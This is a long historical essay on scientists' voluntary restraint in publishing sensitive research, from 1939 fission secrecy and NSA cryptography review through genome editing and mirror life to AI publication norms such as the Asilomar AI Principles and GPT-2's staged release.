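In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that chemists and physicists had discovered uranium fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in two. A chain reaction was possible if each split released enough new neutrons to keep it going. In New York, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

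On 2 February, Szilard (1939) wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group, that he might send a cable proposing to withhold results. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay printing. When the French result appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number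 of neutrons released by each fission, which was crucial, was still unpublished. He also thought continued silence would persuade Joliot-Curie to stop publishing too, because the Americans would know the French results while the French would not know theirs. Fermi reluctantly let George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, decide.

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends worked out a scheme that dealt with the main drawback of restraint, losing credit for being first. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled it to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish the date of each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington that had done similar experiments agreed to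 withhold further papers. Niels Bohr, the most respected figure in the field, doubted that anyone could keep the secret but went along. The organisers also approached John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers.

Joliot-Curie's final answer, in early April, was that he favoured publishing now. The official American account of the bomb project, Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, puts his refusal down to the appearance of a single published letter. Weart's explanation is fuller and more convincing:

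- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- His group feared that others would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money for work on nuclear power.
- They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.
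- They doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany and the Soviet Union.
- An American news release had wrongly credited the Washington group with their discovery, so the secret seemed to be leaking already.

Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to press. On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments. Official research followed in both countries. Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. That seems generous, since the French group had strong reasons to refuse and the first important result was already in print.

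OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a biographical page from the US Department of Energy, describes physicists' effort to censor their own fission research as largely collapsed, but it revived in 1940. Scientists in France, Germany and Britain had stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939, while Americans were still free to publish. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium for help. He proposed a fund to compensate young physicists, who had not yet made their names and would lose most by staying silent. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

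Szilard had already withheld his paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. Then Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how carbon affects neutrons and found that it would be suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but Pegram, who had changed his mind, also asked Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists later measured the same property, got it wrong and abandoned carbon for heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but the case is unusual because the withheld result would have corrected a specific German error.

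In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published an experiment showing the first step in the production of plutonium, which can be used in bombs. They had not seen the connection with fission and did not know they were breaking a rule. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the lapse finally led to organised secrecy.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, persuaded a committee of the academy's research council to consider censorship, and he became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee passed harmless papers and withheld sensitive ones from all but a limited group of researchers. He promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear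 with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks he had stopped American publication of sensitive fission research, with no government participation and more than a year before the United States entered the war.

Like the scheme that had failed in 1939, Breit's let authors keep their claim to priority and gave editors control over publication. But Breit needed agreement only from Americans, he could write on behalf of a national academy, and France was falling to the German army as he wrote. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

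Congress made the arrangement mandatory with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it revised in 1954. The law treats information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in private research (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). In the late 1970s, an American intelligence chief wanted a similar law for cryptography.

### Cryptography in the 1980s

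Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages private. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles that most modern encryption relies on. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, acknowledged that they had used no classified material but still regarded the technique as classified. It feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would learn that their existing codes were weak.

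In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the engineering society organising a conference at Cornell University, warning that presenting papers on cryptography might violate arms export law. He gave only his home address, and the agency said he had acted on his own. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in a history for Stanford's alumni magazine, recounts that the university's lawyer told Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, that publication was legal but that Stanford could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented his two students' papers while they stood beside him on stage, because a professor could better withstand a long lawsuit. Nobody prosecuted them. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and was ordered to keep it secret under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after a public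 outcry.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who took over the NSA in 1977, first sought a law to restrict this research. According to an internal NSA history, his bill was "dead on arrival" because neither Congress nor President Carter's administration wanted more military control over trade or universities. The Justice Department had also concluded in 1978 that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop academics from publishing their own ideas, so the remaining option was a voluntary scheme.

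At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member study group in 1980. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the system the group recommended for a trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two appointed by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the advice.

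This was self-governance in that researchers could stop submitting papers whenever they liked, but a government agency read them. Davida, a member of the study group, voted against any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful against real codes, and that a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

By Wallerstein's count, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme by 1982. It thought two of them affected national security, and it resolved both cases with the authors. Pierce, however, wrote two years later that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the proposal. He took that phrase from a book published in 1982, when the scheme was barely a year old, so Wallerstein's count is better evidence. The count suggests fairly wide participation, because the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year.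 Some researchers certainly stayed out, though, and nobody counted how many sensitive papers they wrote.

Taking part in the NSA's review placed little burden on researchers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to colleagues for comment. Review did not delay publication unless the agency objected, which it seldom did. The NSA itself worried that if the security review and the journal's review happened at the same time, a "blockbuster" paper could pass through both before anybody realised its importance.

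Wallerstein doubted that the model would suit other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The agency understood the mathematics as well as they did, and problem papers were rare. Pierce describes earlier experiments that also suggest scope matters. In the First World War, publications outside the scheme printed information that American reporters had agreed to withhold. In the Second World War, officials issued a narrow code that named the types of military information to withhold, and compliance was generally good.

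The NSA had more influence over funding than over publication. The National Science Foundation, which funded much academic computer science, let the agency review grant proposals on cryptography but kept the final decision. In 1980 the NSA warned that two proposals would produce results too harmful to publish, and it offered to discuss funding the work in the foundation's place. Both researchers eventually received foundation grants, but had to report any results that might need classification.

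The best-known breach came in the summer of 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood on the stage at Cornell, had written a paper on fast, cheap encryption for his employer, Xerox. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that, according to Xerox, NSA officials had preferred that it not be published. An NSA spokeswoman said there was no record of a review. A colleague who had received the paper for comment gave it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed the secrecy, and he sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Gilmore had not agreed to any restrictions, needed only one copy to distribute the paper, and faced no criminal charge. Merkle said he disagreed with Gilmore's decision. The NSA was still approving about 93% of the papers it received.

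The scheme lasted about a decade and then, as Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs, "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied. Banks and software companies now needed codes, so the restraint would have held back an industry rather than a few dozen academics.

Stricter compliance would probably not have done much good. Inman recalled that encryption had spread outside governments far more slowly than he had feared and had done less damage to intelligence. He later said that with hindsight he would have asked how quickly researchers could make strong codes available, because foreign spies had stolen valuable designs from poorly protected computers. Hellman still thinks his predictions were right, but he is troubled that he let his ego decide the matter instead of trying to understand both sides. The research that looked dangerous to the NSA was also the defence against this kind of theft,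 which the agency had not yet noticed, and the voluntary scheme had no procedure for weighing the two risks.

### Heritable genome editing since 2015

Doctors can now treat disease by editing genes in a patient's own cells, and the changes end with that patient. A child born from an edited embryo, however, may pass the changes on to later generations. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made embryo editing a practical possibility after 2012.

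In March 2015 a group of researchers wrote in *Nature* that scientists should not edit human embryos at all and proposed a voluntary moratorium. A week later, in *Science*, a second group strongly discouraged any attempt to produce a child from an edited embryo while society discussed the question, but it did not oppose laboratory research. Its members included Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, and Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both organised Asilomar. The second group's narrower position prevailed in December, when an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. Laboratory research continued, including in China on embryos that could not develop into babies.

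Most geneticists gave up little by this restraint, because CRISPR made too many errors for safe use in embryos, and couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. The rule was also less firm than it looked. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies listed strict conditions under which clinical trials might become permissible, and an ambitious researcher could read that list as encouragement to try.

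He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Hunt (2026) recalls in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that He had meant to make them resistant to HIV. The medical case was weak, because doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child. The announcement came on the eve of a second international summit, in Hong Kong, where He defended the work on stage. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but there is no public record that any of them alerted the authorities. The same failure had occurred in San Francisco in 1977, when senior colleagues knew of a breach and kept quiet.

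The summit's organisers called He's claim deeply disturbing and his conduct irresponsible. They cited an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed study, a failure to protect the participants, and a lack of transparency. Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee, called the episode a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community. The committee judged clinical trials too risky for the time being, but it did not endorse a blanket moratorium and said scientists should begin to define a responsible path towards such trials.

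Others thought this was the wrong response. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, again including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Each country would promise to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, it could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the matter internationally and found broad agreement at home. The two camps disagreed less about what scientists should do that year than about who should decide when clinical use could start. A technical path leaves that decision mostly to scientists, whereas the moratorium would give it to governments and their citizens.

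The scientific community could condemn He Jiankui and his university could dismiss him, as it did, but only the state could imprison him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison, and fined him three million yuan. The court also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born. China had rules against what he did but no specific crime to charge him with, so in 2020 it amended its criminal code to cover the implantation of edited embryos. In this case the law changed because a scientist had broken the field's norms, not because those norms had worked well enough to be made law.

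No one else has credibly announced such a birth. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called it premature. A third summit, in London in 2023, again described heritable editing as unacceptable for now. In May 2025, three groups representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. According to Hunt, 70 countries have laws against heritable editing. Since late 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for trials of it. These laws make it hard to tell how much of the restraint is due to the scientists' norm.

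The norm is becoming harder to keep. Hunt reports that two new studies used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, on very early human embryos. The technique is more precise than the older tool, which could cause large unintended changes, even the loss of a whole chromosome. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who did not take part in the studies, said that she had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier but that the studies restore the possibility of using it as a treatment. Other scientists warned that significant obstacles remain.

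Embryo editing also has commercial backing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, where around 100 people discussed using it to prevent disease and to produce smarter and stronger children. One aim was to introduce investors to companies. That year reporters identified three startups that hoped to edit embryos. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that the new company is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

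Such testing does not break the 2015 norm, which allowed laboratory research. But the norm rested partly on the claim that editing was too dangerous, and the startups are trying to remove that objection. If they succeed, the remaining objections will be ethical, about consent, inequality and designer children. Scientists have no special authority over these questions, and the summits have left them to broad social agreement, which nobody has said how to measure.

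### Mirror life since 2024

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium is a hypothetical organism in which all of this is reversed.

In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report with the evidence. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that prey on bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could cause severe infections and damage ecosystems. The researchers estimated that building one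 was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

Several of the authors had earlier regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Two of them, Adamala and Glass, explained their change of mind in a magazine for biologists, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. They write that they helped found a network of researchers on synthetic cells in 2018 and began work on a mirror cell at around the same time. They describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who seldom call for a ban, but they want this research to stop unless compelling evidence shows that mirror bacteria would not pose unacceptable risks. This places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed, whereas the influenza researchers of 2012 paused while assuring everyone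 that their work was safe.

Members of the group have since discussed the problem with other scientists at meetings, including conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (KZ24, 2026), a Russian-language news report, mentions another conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026 and a warning the same year from the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers. It also reports that RAND proposed a strategy in July to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, arguing that regulation might come too late once a viable organism existed.

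The main scientific objection is that the danger is inferred, because nobody has seen how a mirror organism behaves. British government advisers, according to the same report, noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. It would also find fewer nutrients it could use. The scientists who issued the warning acknowledge this handicap but think that a sufficiently robust mirror bacterium might thrive anyway. Settling the question would require making a mirror bacterium, which is what they want to prevent. Molecular biologists faced a similar difficulty in 1975, but they could test weakened bacteria, and nobody has proposed a mirror bacterium that would be safe to test.

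Enforcement is at an early stage. The scientists who issued the warning have no power over other laboratories, but funders can refuse grants, and companies that supply the unusual mirror-image building blocks can check who is ordering them. The US government included mirror organisms in its funding policy of July 2026, 19 months after the warning, although no scientist had defied the consensus and forced it to act, as He Jiankui did in China.

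Scientists know of no group actively trying to build a mirror organism, according to *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея*, a summary of the debate in the Ukrainian magazine Focus. This is weak evidence of restraint, because no group could build one yet. In 1974, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer gave up experiments that they could have started almost at once, whereas the goal Adamala and Glass abandoned might have taken them more than ten years to reach, and they could continue to build ordinary synthetic cells.

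The biologists who warned against their own project in 2024 still made a sacrifice. A scientist's long-term goals attract students and grants, and it is embarrassing to declare that one's own project was a bad idea. Their warning is also stronger evidence than the same warning from an outsider, since they had reasons to want the opposite conclusion. Restraint is easier at an early stage, when no company has a product to protect, no patients are waiting, and no laboratory is close enough to success to fear that a rival will get there first. Szilard asked for restraint at a similar stage in 1935 and failed, partly because the people he asked did not believe in the danger. The biologists of 2024, by contrast, published their evidence at length and had the support of prominent colleagues.

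Researchers would sacrifice more by giving up some of the steps toward a mirror cell than by giving up the cell itself. Mirror-image molecules are attractive as drugs because they break down slowly in the body and mostly escape the immune system, and the scientists who warned about mirror cells want research on these molecules to continue. Chemists can already make fairly large mirror proteins, but only with great effort. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to build proteins, would make this far easier, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Some researchers want to stop before building one, while others think the medical benefits justify going further. A laboratory that has spent years on mirror proteins would have to abandon work it could do now and that interests drug companies.

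## How have machine-learning researchers tried to govern their own publications?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, invited leading AI researchers to Asilomar to write principles for their field. The principles were general, and signatories did not have to give up any paper or model. The field's first major dispute over publication came two years later, when OpenAI held back a language model. In 2020 the largest machine-learning conference began requiring authors to write about the possible harms of their work.

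### The Asilomar AI Principles

The organisers of the Asilomar AI meeting drew on the setting and reputation of the 1975 meeting but followed a different procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that they collected opinions from published reports on AI, condensed them where they overlapped, and surveyed participants before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft principles and sometimes wrote competing versions. The organisers then surveyed all participants on every version and kept 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90%.

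This gave participants more say over the wording than the molecular biologists had in 1975, when Stanley Cohen complained of having to vote on text he had not seen. But a 90% threshold also removes anything on which a field is seriously divided. The final text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), commits signatories to aims such as these:

- Teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.
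- AI systems should be safe throughout their working lives, and verifiably so where feasible.
- There should be no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
- Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures.

The Asilomar AI Principles do not call for researchers to abandon projects or withhold results. The fourth principle promotes a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency", which seems more like a reason to publish.

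People could also sign the principles without agreeing on what they meant. One principle warns against assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but complained that it seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman AI. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists.

In 2017, Gizmodo reported that the principles had nearly 2,300 endorsements, 880 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The institute's own page now gives two conflicting totals, one of 5,720 signatures and another of 1,200 researchers plus 2,342 others. The exact number matters little, since signing creates no duty that anyone could check. Unlike the molecular biologists of 1975, the AI researchers had not paused any research, and no funder was waiting for their text. The institute first called for a pause in March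 2023, when it asked companies to stop training the most powerful models for six months. A committee of the California State Assembly has analysed a resolution on the principles, but such a resolution expresses an opinion and is not binding.

Both meetings were by invitation, and for similar reasons. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who took part in 2017, told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted a diverse group but also wanted to rely on the knowledge of the people building the systems. Blue and Hogan object that this lets developers set the terms of public debate. They point to an anniversary workshop organised in 2000 by Alexander Capron, a lawyer who had spoken at Asilomar. Many of the original organisers came, and the participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion on biotechnology had become polarised, and commercial interests had undermined scientists'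 claim to govern themselves. Commercial interests were at least as serious a problem in AI in 2017, because companies employed many of the leading researchers.

Blue and Hogan also find the principles vague. The privacy principle, for example, covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them. Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they describe the whole process as a way to strengthen industry's control. In February 2026 the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to act.

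In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out seven principles after a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in April. They want developers to assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, which is closer to a rule about publication than anything in the 2017 Asilomar principles. The conference's five-member secretariat adopted the text based on the discussions, so it is unclear how many of the experts would have voted for it.

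### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the largest version of its language model GPT-2, or the training data and code. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and produced reasonable passages about half the time on familiar subjects. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing, so it released a version less than a tenth of the size instead.

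OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but it expected that only a few organisations could do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May to a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time.

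| Date in 2019 | Size of the released version | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million parameters (later restated as 124 million) | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 345 million (later restated as 355 million) | Samples of text from all four versions; the two larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
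| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting text written by GPT-2 |

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) gives the date of the full release, just under nine months after OpenAI began releasing the model in stages. OpenAI's partners used the time for research. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the best GPT-2 samples. Readers later rated the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version's at 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

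Detection turned out to be difficult. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system might need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. OpenAI released its detector along with the full model, though it acknowledged that this would also help people evade detection.

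By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The model may have been less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, the delay may have worked, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. Nine months of monitoring by one company is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Replications before the full release

By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a model of the largest size. Some other developers also limited their releases. Hugging Face declined to publish the large version of a conversational model based on GPT-2. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator because similar models were already public. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of Grover, a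 model built to write fake news so that researchers could study how to detect it.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, announced that he had trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he planned to release it on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him otherwise. A week after his first posts, he announced that he would not release it and thanked the people who had argued with him. He gave up less than he had expected, since he reported in his *Addendum* that the copy performed significantly worse than the original. But he wrote that his main arguments did not depend on the model's quality.

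Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues to release a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 after OpenAI's August release and before its final one. OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too* was meant to show that it was not. By the time of their release, NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, and others released larger language models during the autumn.

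The students had never agreed to hold anything back, and neither had Joliot-Curie when he rejected the physicists' scheme in 1939. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to complete a test case that later developers could learn from.

### Arguments over withholding the model

Critics said that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a way to attract publicity. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first defended openness by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a language model in full, he said such models did carry dangers, but that researchers needed access to find and guard against malicious uses.

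Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced much of the dispute to three beliefs:

- **Risk.** Supporters of restraint worried about misuse. Opponents worried that a few rich laboratories and countries would control the technology.
- **Effectiveness.** If another group will publish soon, withholding may achieve nothing. If defenders can use the delay to prepare, even a short one helps.
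- **The future.** Someone who expects much more dangerous models soon has reason to practise restraint on a fairly harmless one.

The best defence of what OpenAI did is that the field needs practice, because if it waits until a model is clearly dangerous, it will have no procedures ready. But if researchers raise an alarm over something that turns out to be mild, people may not believe the next warning. Whittlestone and Ovadya also thought it important to have an established process with outside participants, which would stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. OpenAI had no such process; it consulted others but made the final decision alone.

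They also noted that most researchers leave out something needed to run their systems, usually for practical or commercial reasons. A laboratory can choose what to release, when, and to whom, so it has many options between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing.

Looking back in 2024 on the GPT-2 release, which he had worked on, Jack Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies, since it is hard to predict how severe the effects will be (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still supported the original announcement's recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically. By then GPT-2 was also much easier to reproduce. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) described how to train the smallest version from scratch on a single server.

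### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Many people on both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed their arguments from computer security. In that field, researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, allow time for a repair and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether the same reasoning works for AI. They asked only whether publishing a result increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They did not consider accidents or the general benefits of open science, so a paper could help attackers on balance and still be worth publishing.

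How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and on whether they can understand and use what researchers publish. Publication therefore matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it.

Withholding only GPT-2's weights would have been a sensible compromise for OpenAI if its main worry were people with moderate skill and few resources. A government with its own AI researchers might need nothing from OpenAI, and a swindler who cannot program would get little from a technical paper. A small group with some programming skill and little money would still have a lot of work to do if it had only the paper, and a large computing bill if it also had the training code. The finished weights would remove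 most of that bill.

Publication may help defenders by warning them of a danger or helping them find a solution. That benefit is small if they already knew about the danger, if few people will work on a solution, if no good solution exists, or if a solution would be too costly to spread. The table shows how some of these factors apply to a software flaw and to an AI system that imitates people.

| Factor | Flaw in a program | AI that imitates people |
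|---|---|---|
| Could attackers have found it themselves? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states could, but many wrongdoers lack the expertise and computing power |
| Is a warning useful? | Yes, if it reveals one hidden flaw among many | Less so if the misuse is obvious or large technology companies already know |
| Is there a good defence? | Programmers can often write a complete repair within weeks | Often not, because the weakness is an ordinary human habit |
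| Can the defence reach everyone? | Automatic updates can install it | Many people may have to change their behaviour |

Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that is too useful to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it would mean monitoring private calls and tolerating false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter out the model's most recognisable articles, the rest were harder to detect.

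Some discoveries outside AI are even less suited to the computer-security approach. In 2003 a researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Similarly, a uranium centrifuge design that helps one country build a bomb is of no use to a neighbouring country trying to build better shelters.

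Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not count cases, so the size of that fraction is unknown. Their argument is also weaker when people use AI to attack software rather than other people. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders who can repair them quickly, so the older computer-security argument for publishing flaws may still apply.

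Shevlane and Dafoe also answer the most common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. A researcher who considers only her own paper may correctly conclude that holding it back changes nothing, so they want her to ask instead what decision she would like the whole field to make. This does not remove the collective-action problem, but it prevents each laboratory from using the others' expected behaviour to justify its own.

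### Release practice since GPT-2

Developers have replaced staged release with several different practices. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online service without releasing the weights. Many companies now do the same with their most capable models, while other developers publish weights at launch, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Companies that still release a model in stages usually give more users access over time rather than publish a series of larger versions.

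Keeping model weights private has given companies more control over misuse, but it is also how they earn money, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive matters more. Academic researchers have become more dependent on these companies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a study in which scientists' adoption of closed models was growing by 336% a year, compared with 20% for models with public weights. The same study found that the median model scientists adopted in 2024 was 26 times smaller than the median model developers built that year, whereas the gap in 2019 was less than twofold. Restricted release is probably not the only cause, since large models are also expensive to run.

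### What conferences ask of authors

Machine-learning researchers build careers on the papers that conferences accept, so conferences play much of the role that journals play in biology. The most prestigious is NeurIPS, a general AI conference. In 2020 it required authors to add a statement on their work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. The organisers could also reject a paper on ethical grounds even if the science was good.

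In their statements, some authors discussed particular ways people might misuse their method, while others wrote a few general sentences or said that the requirement did not apply to theoretical work. The latter responses are understandable, since a mathematician who improves a training method can't easily foresee its uses, and reviewers had no agreed standard for judging the statements. The organisers rejected only a handful of that year's more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

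The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to develop something more consistent. It had discussed publication norms with OpenAI during the GPT-2 release, and in 2021 it published six recommendations:

- Researchers should disclose more in their papers, including possible harmful consequences, and should treat discussion of such consequences as normal.
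- Heads of laboratories should review possible consequences early in a project, and should commend researchers who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should include such consequences in peer review, and should set up a separate process for papers that raise serious concerns.

The advice on early review matters because conferences and journals review research late in the process, whereas a laboratory head can change a project early on. But the Partnership could not make anyone follow its advice, and a commendation is a small reward compared with a published paper.

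In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, in which authors say whether they have discussed possible negative effects and may explain why the question does not apply. Later versions also cover safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse. If a technical reviewer raises an ethical concern, specialist reviewers can examine the paper and advise the organisers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) introduced a required impact statement in 2024. Its template included a standard sentence for authors who thought no consequence needed special mention. Researchers with harmless papers therefore don't have to invent dangers, but those who haven't thought about the question can use the same sentence.

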